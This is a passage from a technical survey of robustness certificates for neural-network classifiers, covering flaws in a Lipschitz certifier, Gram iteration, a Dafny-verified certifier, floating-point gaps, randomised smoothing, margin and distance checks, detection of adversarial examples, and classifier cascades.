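The first concerns the power method, which the program uses to find how far a layer can stretch a change. The method repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by the layer's weights, rescaling the list to length 1 each time. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a billionth to the length before dividing. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but with very small weights the length can be far less than a billionth. The list then shrinks in every round, so the estimate of L is too low and the radius is too high.

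To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits. They then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58, but they found counterexamples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could publish such a network online and mislead users who rely on the program to test it.

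The second error affects inputs on which all classes have the same score. These lie exactly on the decision boundary, so they should fail the check at any radius. When the program looked for the runner-up class, it excluded every class tied for the highest score, not just the predicted class. With no classes left to compare, it certified the input at every radius. An attacker who knows the network's weights can search for such inputs. The third error is due to rounding. For extremely small weights, the program computed a constant of exactly zero and certified everything.

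Even without these errors, the power method is a poor choice for a certifier because it approaches the right value from below. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. This method multiplies the weight matrix by its transpose, repeats this with the result, and computes a bound from the sum of the squared entries. For example, a layer that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged has a constant of 2.

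| Rounds | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping early makes Gram iteration too cautious but makes the power method unsound.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs about the code. They proved that the computed constants limit how fast the gap between each pair of scores can change, and that the program issues a certificate only if no point within the radius has a different class. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The program computes a separate constant for each pair of classes, which avoids the √2, and it uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers.

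The exact calculations are slow, but the program computes the constants only once for each network. After that, checking a prediction takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network.

| Images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified | Correct and certified | Time for the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
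| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The original program certified 95.76% of the digits, only 0.02 points more than the proved version, and attacks showed that at most about 97.5% could be robust. The results for photographs are much weaker. The check would reject more than half of them, and the network misclassified about a fifth of the photographs that the check certified. The certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without offsets, and Tobler and colleagues suspect that such networks are too simple to be both accurate and robust on photographs.

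### Rounding in the classifier itself

The Dafny proof leaves a gap because it describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the actual network uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of the ReLU. This function never falls as x rises in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

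These errors are tiny, but they can add up over many layers, and Manino and colleagues write that they are large enough to invalidate many proofs about neural networks. A simple remedy would be to subtract an allowance from the margin. If rounding shifts each score by at most η at every input in the neighbourhood, the computed margin can be off by 2η at x and by another 2η at the altered input, so the radius becomes

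(margin − 4η) / (√2·L)

With a margin of 0.5, L = 1 and η = 0.001, this lowers the radius only from 0.354 to 0.351. Proving a value for η is the hard part.

In principle, general software verification tools could analyse the network's code directly, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 problems, from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. For now, a Lipschitz certificate is therefore most trustworthy when the margin is well above the minimum needed to pass.

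### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, even one without a Lipschitz constant. It makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the original classifier on the noisy copies, and returns the most frequent class. This procedure approximates a smoothed classifier, which always returns the class that is most probable under the noise.

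Let p be the probability of that class, and let Φ⁻¹(p) be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Brau and colleagues explain in their tutorial that Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, however irregular the original classifier is. A change to the input of size r can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ. The class keeps its majority as long as p is above one half, which means that Φ⁻¹(p) is above zero. The certified radius is therefore

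R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. The radius can be larger if the remaining votes are split among several classes. Brau and colleagues give the general formula as (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the runner-up class. If p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.38 instead of 0.13.

For the one-input network at x = 1, the noise has to lower x by more than 0.8 to change the class. With σ = 0.5, p is 0.945 and R = 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which is the exact distance. The Lipschitz certificate gave only 0.3.

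However, this guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. Suppose the original network also assigned class B to every x between 0.95 and 0.98. Only about 2% of the noisy copies of x = 1 would fall in this band, so p would still be 0.92 and R about 0.71. The smoothed classifier is stable over that distance, but the original network has a counterexample 0.02 away. A system that uses the certificate must also use the smoothed classifier's answer, which may differ from the original one. A hospital that has tested and approved the original classifier would therefore have to test the smoothed one too.

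The program cannot compute p exactly, so it estimates p from samples. To be conservative, it uses a lower limit that has only a small probability, such as 0.1%, of being above the true value. The table shows the largest radius the program can certify with σ = 0.5, which requires all noisy copies to receive the same class.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
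| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |

If only 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the radius is about 0.56 rather than 0.64. With a classifier that takes 10 milliseconds per run, 1,000 copies take ten seconds unless the computer processes many at once. A system that checks 10,000 inputs a day, with a 0.1% chance of error on each, could overestimate p for as many as ten of them on an average day. Increasing σ raises the possible radius but makes the copies harder to classify, so engineers usually train the original classifier on noisy inputs.

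### Following the gradient to the boundary

A short search along a line can also estimate the distance without replacing the classifier. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, start at the input and move in the direction in which the predicted class's lead over a rival shrinks fastest. They repeatedly halve an interval on this line to find where the lead reaches zero, then do the same for every other rival. Their estimate, t, is the shortest distance from the input to any of these points.

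The true distance d can never be larger than t, because the line does reach the boundary. For a lower limit, Brau and colleagues prove that smooth classifiers have a zone around the boundary in which

t/ρ < d ≤ t

for a chosen factor ρ between √2 and 2. Close to a smooth boundary, the fastest direction points almost straight at the nearest boundary point, so t cannot be much too long. A smaller ρ gives a tighter estimate but a narrower zone.

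With the paper's recommended value of ρ = 1.461, an input fails a check for a radius of 0.3 if t is below 0.3, and passes if t is above 1.461 × 0.3 = 0.438. Between those values, the check is inconclusive. The rule also covers inputs outside the zone, provided the zone is wider than 0.3, because those inputs are more than 0.3 from the boundary.

Nobody can compute the width of the zone for a real network, because it depends on the smallest gradient and the sharpest curvature near the boundary. Brau and colleagues instead estimate it from test images whose distance to the boundary they have measured with slower methods. The estimated width was 0.59 for handwritten digits and 0.58 for traffic signs, but only 0.13 for photographs and 0.08 for clothing. A failed check is reliable because the search has found a point on the boundary, but a passed check is not a certificate because it is only as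 reliable as the estimated width.

The proof also requires a smooth score whose gradient is nonzero near the boundary. ReLU networks are not smooth, although Brau and colleagues argue that a smooth function can stand in for them. The method cannot start from x = 1 on the one-input network, for the same reason that projected gradient descent cannot.

The search takes about 17 runs of the network for each rival class, or roughly 150 for ten classes. The slow method that Brau and colleagues used as a reference took more than 30,000 runs. On test images fairly close to the boundary, t averaged 25% longer than the measured distance for digits and 71% longer for photographs. DeepFool, which corrects its direction after each step, came closer to the measured distance on three of the four data sets but has no proven error limit.

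Within the estimated zones, t/ρ should never exceed the measured distance, but it did for about 8 of 3,282 images. CLEVER, an earlier method that uses gradients at random nearby points to estimate a lower limit on the distance, gave too high a value for 32% to 67% of the images, depending on the data set. However, CLEVER had only 20 evaluations per class in that comparison, and Brau and colleagues give its recommended number as 512,000.

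## Are predictions far from the boundary more often right?

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but users mostly want to know whether it is correct. A boundary check helps with this only if errors are rarer far from the decision boundary than close to it. Write d(x) for the distance to the boundary and t for a threshold. The check separates more reliable predictions from less reliable ones if

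P(correct | d(x) ≥ t) > P(correct | d(x) < t)

Establishing this requires labelled data as well as the classifier, because the formula refers to the true classes.

### Why errors might cluster near the boundary

Predictions far from the boundary are more often right partly because training usually puts the boundary slightly in the wrong place. Suppose each input is a single number and the true class changes at 0, but the learned boundary is at 0.2. All the errors then lie between 0 and 0.2, so every prediction more than 0.2 from the learned boundary is right.

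Overlap between classes has a similar effect. Suppose a measurement follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in two equally common classes, with a mean of −1 in one and +1 in the other. The best boundary is at 0, and a prediction at distance d from it is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2d)). The probability is 55% at a distance of 0.1, 88% at 1 and 98% at 2.

Both arguments assume that the learned boundary is close to the true one wherever inputs occur, that new inputs resemble the training data, and that the kinds of change that separate easily confused classes count as small under the distance measure. If errors have a cause unrelated to the boundary, such as a form of a disease that doesn't affect the recorded features, the error rate may be the same at every distance.

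The second example also shows that distance can predict errors well and still be redundant. In that example, the chance of being right depends only on distance, so a well-fitted classifier's probabilities would rank the inputs in the same order. A boundary check therefore has to predict errors better than the classifier's own probabilities do, not just better than random guessing.

### Verified distances for digits and photographs

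Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, measured certified radii for 34 networks, 31 that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and three that classify small photographs (CIFAR-10). They used the verification program ERAN, which checks whether a network is locally robust at an input for a given L∞ radius. They ran it with larger and smaller radii to narrow down the largest one it could prove.

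ERAN's complete method took 11 seconds per question on a network of about 100 neurons. The incomplete method took less than a second, and on that network its nonzero radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. Liu and colleagues used the incomplete method for the larger networks.

The table gives average radii for three of the networks, and each average covers only ten images. FGSM is a fast attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.1 in these tests, while C&W and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

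| Network | Accuracy | Correct | Misclassified | FGSM | C&W | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 95.82% | 0.0227 | 0.0056 | 0.0091 | 0.0020 | 0.0009 |
| Digits, convolutional | 98.62% | 0.0175 | 0.0064 | 0.0055 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Photographs | 73.66% | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

Correctly classified images had a larger average radius than misclassified ones in all 34 networks. Liu and colleagues therefore propose rejecting every input whose certified radius is below a threshold. Once the threshold is set, checking an input takes a single ERAN query.

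They tested the rule on the convolutional digit network with 100 random images of each kind. The last two columns below show their rejection rates applied to the full test set of 10,000 images, 138 of which this network misclassifies.

| Threshold | Correct images rejected | Misclassified images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 1% | 69% | 49% | 99.56% |
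| 0.010 | 4% | 80% | 22% | 99.71% |
| 0.014 | 16% | 95% | 8% | 99.92% |

At a threshold of 0.010, the rule would reject about 505 images and catch 110 of the 138 errors. Rejecting 505 images at random would catch about seven. This is strong evidence that this network's errors cluster near its decision boundary. However, the network classifies nearly four in five of the rejected images correctly, so a prediction that fails the check is worth reviewing but is still probably right.

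The results are weaker for photographs. The gap in radius between correctly classified and misclassified images is smaller, and the images altered by FGSM have radii as large as those of correctly classified images. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy, and note that the verifiers of the time could not handle the more accurate networks.

They also don't compare the certified radius with the network's own probability or margin. Misclassified digits tend to have low margins too, so a threshold on the margin might have caught many of the same errors without a verifier.

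### Comparing methods at the same rejection rate

A check can usually raise accuracy on the inputs it keeps by rejecting more inputs, so a fair comparison has each method reject the same number. Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten inputs right. A boundary check that rejects three inputs, including both errors, leaves an accuracy of 100%. A probability threshold that rejects only one input, an error, leaves an accuracy of 8/9, or 89%. These figures don't show that the boundary check is better, because the threshold might also have caught both errors if it had rejected three inputs.

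An accuracy-rejection curve allows reliability measures to be compared at every rejection rate. It plots the accuracy on the remaining inputs as inputs are rejected in order from least to most reliable according to a measure. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. For a classifier with accuracy a, the area is about a if the ordering is unrelated to correctness, and a(1 − ln a) if all the errors are rejected first and the data set is large. With a = 0.9, these areas are 0.900 and 0.995, so a difference of 0.01 between two measures is about a tenth of the possible improvement.

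A yes/no check with one fixed radius gives only one point on such a curve. To compare the check with the margin, an evaluator can reject as many inputs as the check does, choosing those with the lowest margins. The GRACE experiment lacked this control.

Another fair method is to hold the rate of false alarms constant. Carvalho (2023), in *Safety Monitoring for Machine Learning in Critical Applications*, a master's thesis from Coimbra, sets up a comparison of this kind. It covers five monitors based on three approaches:

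- a second model that learns to predict the first one's errors
- the distance to the decision boundary
- clusters of training data, which indicate whether the training set covers the new input

Carvalho applies the monitors to a support vector machine and a neural network on nine data sets and compares how many errors they detect when the false positive rate is at most 15%. A learned monitor can detect errors anywhere if it has enough labelled examples of them, while clustering can reveal unfamiliar inputs that lie far from any boundary.

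A false positive rate of 15% is high when the classifier is accurate. If 95% of its predictions are right, the monitor would raise false alarms on 14.25% of all inputs, while the classifier would be wrong on only 5%. Even if the monitor caught every error, only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

### Does distance add anything to the margin?

The margin and the softmax probability, which extends the logistic conversion to more than two classes, require no extra computation because the classifier computes its scores anyway. The two measures rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but their rankings can differ when there are more, because the probability also depends on the lower-ranked scores.

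In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested how closely the margin tracks distance from the boundary. They call a classifier margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the larger margin is farther from the boundary. They prove that a margin threshold can separate robust inputs from fragile ones without error at every radius if and only if the classifier is margin-consistent. For such a classifier, an exact boundary check rejects the same inputs as a well-chosen margin threshold.

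Real networks meet the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure the agreement. It is the share of input pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.75 means that the measures agree on 87.5% of pairs. The researchers estimated distance using an attack that searches for the smallest successful change to an input.

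| Images and measure of distance | Networks | τ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ (exceptions) | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

The correlation was strong for nearly all of these networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. For L∞ on the two CIFAR datasets, Ngnawé and colleagues set a margin threshold that catches 95% of the images whose predicted class an attack can change by altering each pixel by at most 8/255. This threshold wrongly flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust images for the 30 strongly consistent networks, and about 83% for the two exceptions.

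For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network that uses the classifier's internal features to estimate an input's distance to the decision boundary. They used 5,000 training images with measured distances. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one classifier and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. The method needs slow distance measurements only during training.

All the networks were trained to resist small changes to their inputs. Ordinary networks are so fragile that nearly every image lies close to the boundary, and Ngnawé and colleagues consider distance less meaningful for them. So the correlations don't show that the margin is a good substitute for distance in an ordinary network. An engineer would have to measure the distances on a sample of images before relying on the margin.

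For the networks with high correlations, a verifier would add little if used only to rank inputs. Unlike the margin, however, it can provide a certificate or a counterexample for a neighbourhood the user chooses.

Neither measure identifies errors directly, and many fragile predictions are right. Ngnawé and colleagues report that the most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 92.16% of images correctly, but only 67.73% were both correct and resistant to attack at 8/255. At least 24.43% of the images were correct but fragile, while 7.84% were wrong. Even if every wrong image failed a boundary check at this radius, at most 24% of the images that failed would be misclassified.

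### Changing the classifier instead of the input

A related method measures how much the classifier itself could change before its prediction for an input changes. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) develops this idea for generative classifiers, which estimate the joint probability p(c, f) of each class c and each combination of features f. An example is naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class.

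They mix the estimated distribution p with an arbitrary distribution q:

(1 − ε)·p + ε·q

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε for which some choice of q changes the predicted class or creates a tie. The most damaging q gives all its probability to the runner-up class together with the features of the input. This leads to

ε = Δ/(1 + Δ)

where Δ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the top class and the runner-up.

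For example, suppose the joint probabilities of a patient's features with each of two classes are 0.06 and 0.02. The predicted class has a probability of 0.06/0.08 = 75%, and ε is 0.04/1.04, or about 0.038. A second patient has a rarer combination of features, with joint probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002. The predicted class again has a probability of 75%, but ε is only about 0.0004. Much less contamination would change the second prediction because the estimated probability of that patient's features is so low.

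A "local" version for naive Bayes changes each of the classifier's probability tables separately. It has no simple formula, but *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) reduces this kind of calculation to finding the smallest root of a function that never increases, which standard numerical methods do quickly. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) extends the approach to classifiers without a joint distribution and uses it to choose among classifiers.

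Detavernier and De Bock first tested the measures on artificial data with three classes and four features. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 examples and replaced up to 40% of the training distribution with a random one, so that the training data no longer matched the test data. Five common measures of uncertainty, including one minus the probability of the predicted class, became worse at identifying errors as the training sets shrank and the mismatch grew. The performance of the two robustness measures declined less, and dropped considerably only with the smallest training sets and the largest mismatch.

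The result was less clear on real data. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, compared areas under accuracy-rejection curves on 14 data sets, again with naive Bayes. The uncertainty measure in their main table is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes.

| Measure | Average area over the 14 data sets | Data sets on which it beats entropy |
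|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.880 | – |
| Robustness, simple formula | 0.821 | 3 |
| Robustness, local version | 0.878 | 6 |

The paper also combines the two rankings of the inputs, with weights fitted to the training data. Combining entropy with local robustness raised the average area to 0.884. The combination beat both measures on four data sets, tied with the better one on four and did worse than it on six. The improvement was small on average, and less consistent than the paper's claim that the hybrid outperforms both approaches might suggest. On data about student performance in Portuguese, local robustness alone scored 0.928 and entropy alone 0.890, while on heart scans entropy scored 0.946 and local robustness 0.892.

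Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the comparison to generative forests, which are related to decision trees, and to real data that differ between training and use. They report that robustness can outperform uncertainty in both settings, and that combining the two can improve on either alone.

Uncertainty and robustness might complement each other. A measure of uncertainty has to estimate how far the classifier is from the truth, which is difficult if the new data come from a different source than the training data. Robustness only measures how large an error in the classifier could be without changing the prediction. This argument could also apply to changes in the input, but the experiments don't test that. They use small tables with discrete features, and change the classifier but not the input.

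### Stable errors

As the linear example showed, an unfamiliar input can lie far from the boundary. Liu and colleagues assume that every input belongs to one of the classes, so their error rates don't apply to a digit classifier that receives a photograph of a cat. The simple robustness formula for generative classifiers offers some protection, because Δ is the gap between the two classes' probabilities multiplied by the probability of the features. An input with very improbable features therefore has low robustness, even if its class seems certain. Most neural network classifiers don't estimate how common an input is, so they need a separate check, such as one based on clusters of training data.

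Systematic mistakes in the training labels can also cause stable errors. If a hospital consistently mislabels one type of tumour in its training records, the classifier will probably learn the wrong label, and typical examples of the tumour may lie far from the boundary. A few isolated mistakes would be less harmful, because the correct examples around them would outweigh them. Even in the digit experiment, which was an easy task, 20% of the misclassified images passed the check at a threshold of 0.010.

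Lastly, the prediction may stay the same when the true class changes. Suppose the invented risk score from earlier, 0.05 × age + creatinine + 0.8 × diabetes − 5, is correct, but a classifier ignores creatinine and uses 0.05 × age + 0.8 × diabetes − 4 instead. The classifier gives a patient of 70 without diabetes a score of −0.5, which means low risk. If only creatinine varies, this prediction gets a certificate for any range. Yet at a creatinine of 2.0 the true score is +0.5, which means high risk. The simpler classifier passes the check more often than the correct score would because it ignores creatinine.

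This makes the share of inputs that pass the check a poor way to compare the quality of classifiers. It is also another reason to limit the neighbourhood to changes that don't alter the true class.

### Different verdicts from equally accurate networks

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network, such as its starting weights. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks that differed only in their seeds to classify handwritten digits. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify its predictions on the same 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

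| Images | L∞ radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the digit networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. The share certified varied less among the Mars networks, which detect frost in satellite images, than among the digit networks, but it still varied far more than the Mars networks' accuracy.

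Le and Cao report a gap of 83 percentage points between the networks with the most and the fewest certificates, so at least 83 of the 100 images got a certificate from one network but not the other. Both networks classify more than 99% of test images correctly, so the gap in certificates cannot reflect a similar gap in the chance of being right. Some certificates may be missing because of the time limit, but a system that treats time-outs as failures would have the same problem.

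The choice of radius explains part of the spread. Raising it from 0.006 to 0.008 cuts the average share certified from 82% to 22%, so many images must have distances in this narrow range. If one network's distances are all slightly shorter than another's, a fixed radius will produce very different numbers of certificates, though the two networks could still agree on which images are closest to the boundary. Le and Cao compare totals for each network, so their results don't rule this out.

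Passing a boundary check at a given radius, such as 0.007, does not correspond to a fixed level of confidence, so the radius or threshold should be tested on labelled data for the network in use, and again after every retraining. A radius set from a known measurement error should not be changed to suit the network, because the check would then no longer test whether that error could change the prediction. Labelled data are still needed in that case to measure how often predictions that pass are right.

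Picking the seed with the most certificates may not help either. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the networks' results on one half with their results on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for Mars frost, so a network that did well on the first half of the Mars images often did no better than other networks on the second. Some of this inconsistency is probably chance, since each half had only 50 images. The networks were also trained in the ordinary way, and networks trained for certification may vary less.

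### Deliberate attacks

A sound boundary check gives one guarantee that doesn't depend on how an attacker works. Suppose the classifier gets an input x right, and an attacker changes it by at most ε into x' so that the class changes. Then x lies within ε of x' and has a different class, which makes it a counterexample for x'. A sound check with radius ε must therefore reject x'. (This needs a symmetrical neighbourhood such as a ball. With asymmetrical limits, x might lie outside the neighbourhood of x'.)

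The guarantee covers only changes of up to ε per pixel. With a threshold ε of 0.010 for the digit network, the rule also rejected 97% of the 100 random FGSM images with changes of up to 0.1, and all of the C&W and HopSkipJump images. These are only observations about three attacks, and they may partly reflect how the attacks work. An attack that seeks the smallest successful change leaves the image right next to the boundary, where a boundary check is most likely to detect it. An attacker who knows about the check has a reason to make a larger change.

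Liu and colleagues recognise this risk. They suggest also testing whether the radii of recent inputs still follow the normal distribution they often found for correctly classified images, so that an attacker would have to imitate that distribution too. But the radii for nine of their 34 networks failed the test for a normal distribution, and they didn't try the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

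A secure detector must catch every altered input within an attacker's reach, but a test on known attacks covers only the inputs that those attacks produce. An attacker can study the detector and look for inputs it misses. Ngnawé and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. In their own work on the margin, Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially designed inputs to future research.

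They also cite Tramèr's 2022 paper, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them*, as showing that the two problems are equivalent. A short argument shows how to turn a detector into a robust classifier. Suppose a system accepts an input x and classifies it correctly, and for every change to x of up to ε, it either rejects the altered input or still gives the right class. To classify an input z, the new classifier searches all points within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and returns the class the system gives that point. If z is within ε/2 of x, the search must succeed, because x is such a point. Every accepted point it could find is within ε of x, so the system gives it the right class. The new classifier is therefore robust to changes of up to ε/2, although the search may take far too long to be practical.

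This argument can be used to judge claims about detectors. Suppose someone claims that a detector for CIFAR-10 photographs stops every attack of up to 16/255, and that the system using it accepts and correctly classifies 90% of unaltered images. If so, the system could be converted into a classifier with at least 90% accuracy under any attack of up to 8/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Ngnawé and colleagues examined had 67.73% accuracy under attacks of that size, so the claim would need much stronger evidence than a list of known attacks that the detector caught.

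## How can boundary checks choose among or weight several classifiers?

Each classifier in an ensemble has its own decision boundary, so an input can pass one member's boundary check and fail another's. The system then has to combine the members' predictions and check results into one answer. It can send the input to a fallback classifier when a check fails, as in the experiment with GRACE and PURSUIT, or use the prediction of the classifier whose boundary is farthest from the input. It can also weight each classifier's vote by the input's distance from that classifier's boundary, or abstain if the input fails every check.

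### A fallback after a failed check

The simplest rule is a cascade:

1. Run the first classifier and its boundary check.
2. If the input passes, return the predicted class.
3. If it fails, repeat with the next classifier.
4. If the input reaches the last classifier, return that classifier's answer without a check.

Running the classifiers in sequence requires a boundary check for every classifier except the last. Later classifiers run only on inputs that fail the earlier checks, so the average computation per input stays low if most inputs pass.

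With two classifiers, the effect on accuracy follows from a short formula. Let D be the set of deferred inputs, meaning those that go to the fallback:

change in accuracy = P(D) × (fallback's accuracy on D − first classifier's accuracy on D)

The cascade beats the first classifier only if the fallback is more accurate on the deferred inputs. The fallback's overall accuracy doesn't settle this. Suppose the check defers 100 of 1,000 inputs, and an engineer can choose between two fallbacks:

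| | Right on all 1,000 | Right on the 100 deferred | Right answers from the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 900 | 60 | – |
| Fallback A | 950 | 55 | 895 |
| Fallback B | 800 | 70 | 910 |

Fallback A has the highest overall accuracy and makes the cascade worse than the first classifier alone. Fallback B has the lowest and improves it. (With A available, the best choice is to drop the cascade and use A for everything.)

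An engineer can test the condition by running both classifiers on labelled inputs that fail the check. Only inputs that exactly one of them classifies correctly affect the result. If the fallback is right on 18 of 30 such inputs and the first classifier on the other 12, the cascade gains six correct answers. But two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least this uneven about 36% of the time, so a reliable comparison requires more data.

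A fallback classifier helps near the first classifier's boundary only if it makes fewer errors there. In the earlier example with a true boundary at 0 and a learned one at 0.2, a fallback with its boundary at 0.05 would correct most of the errors. In the example with two overlapping normal distributions, a prediction 0.1 from the best boundary is right only 55% of the time, and no classifier using the same measurement can do better. A fallback could help there only if it had more information, such as a second blood test.

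### Cascades that defer on confidence

Most cascades use the classifier's own probability instead of a boundary check. Each classifier answers if its highest class probability is above a threshold, and otherwise the next one runs. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, compare this rule with the best possible one. They prove that the best rule for two classifiers defers an input x exactly when

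P(fallback is right | x) − P(first classifier is right | x) > c

where c is the cost of running the fallback, expressed as a probability of error. With c = 0.05, the fallback has to be more than five percentage points likelier to be right. A wrong decision about deferral costs little when the two sides of this inequality are close.

The best rule depends on both classifiers, while a probability threshold takes only the first one into account. The threshold still works perfectly if ranking the inputs by the first classifier's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its lead over the fallback. One such case is a fallback that has the same chance of being right on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which the threshold can fail:

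- The fallback is a specialist that does well only on some classes, so some inputs go to it that the first classifier handles better.
- Some inputs have random labels, so both classifiers perform at chance level and deferring wastes computation.
- The data change after training, so the first classifier's probabilities no longer match its accuracy.

A boundary check has the same weakness in the first two situations because it also examines only the first classifier. In the third situation, its certificates remain valid, but the relation between distance and accuracy may change.

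As a remedy, Jitkrittum and colleagues study a small additional model that learns from labelled examples to predict how much more likely the fallback is to be right. They report that this can significantly improve on the probability threshold in all three situations. Distance to the boundary could be an input to such a model, though they don't test this.

Training the fallback specifically on difficult inputs gave little or no benefit on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Evaluation of Confidence-based Ensembling in Deep Learning Image Classification*, Rosales, Popov and Paulitsch (2023) trained one network on all 1.2 million training images and a second only on those the first was uncertain about. None of the resulting two-network cascades was more accurate than the first network alone. A cascade of three networks, with a larger training set for the third, beat the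 first network by only 0.10%. When no network was confident, using the most confident network's prediction worked better than using the last network's.

The researchers suspect that the later networks had too little training data and that many of the "difficult" images were mislabeled. Their uncertainty measure may also have contributed. It is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the highest class probability. This makes sense with two classes, because p is then at least 0.5. With 1,000 classes, p can be 0.05, which gives the same low uncertainty as 0.95, so the cascade could accept some of its least certain predictions.

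Fallbacks also can't correct errors that they share with the first classifier. In Inoue's experiment with two GoogLeNets, the networks shared 43 errors in the most confident tenth of the photographs. In the next tenth, the first network made 139 errors, and the second gave a different answer on only three of them. Stopping early on confident inputs therefore saves computation and loses almost no accuracy, but it leaves these errors uncorrected.

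Inoue's cascade runs networks one at a time and averages their probabilities. It stops when the predicted class's average probability exceeds 0.5 by more than the variation between networks could explain. At a 95% confidence level, it stops if three networks give the predicted class 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, but runs another network if they give it 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

To test whether a boundary check is a better basis for deferral than a probability or a margin, one would compare a cascade that uses the check with one that uses the probability or margin, giving both the same fallback and having them defer the same share of inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues found that margin and distance largely agree in some networks, and there the margin and boundary-check cascades would defer many of the same inputs.

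### Following the classifier with the greatest distance

A system can also run every classifier and choose between their answers, which is a form of dynamic classifier selection:

1. Run all the classifiers on the input.
2. Measure the distance from the input to each classifier's boundary.
3. Convert the distances to a common scale.
4. Return the class predicted by the classifier with the largest converted distance.

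This rule needs a number for each classifier, so a yes/no check is not enough. The numbers should come from the same method and the same measure of change. If one classifier has a tight certified radius and another a loose one, the rule favours the first even when the true distances are equal.

The conversion matters because raw distances aren't comparable across classifiers. Suppose an input lies 0.3 from classifier 1's boundary and 0.5 from classifier 2's, and the typical distances on labelled validation data are 0.2 and 1.0 respectively.

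| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 0.3 | 0.5 | Classifier 2 |
| Distance divided by typical distance | 1.5 | 0.5 | Classifier 1 |
| Share of validation inputs at this distance classified correctly | 78% | 88% | Classifier 2 |

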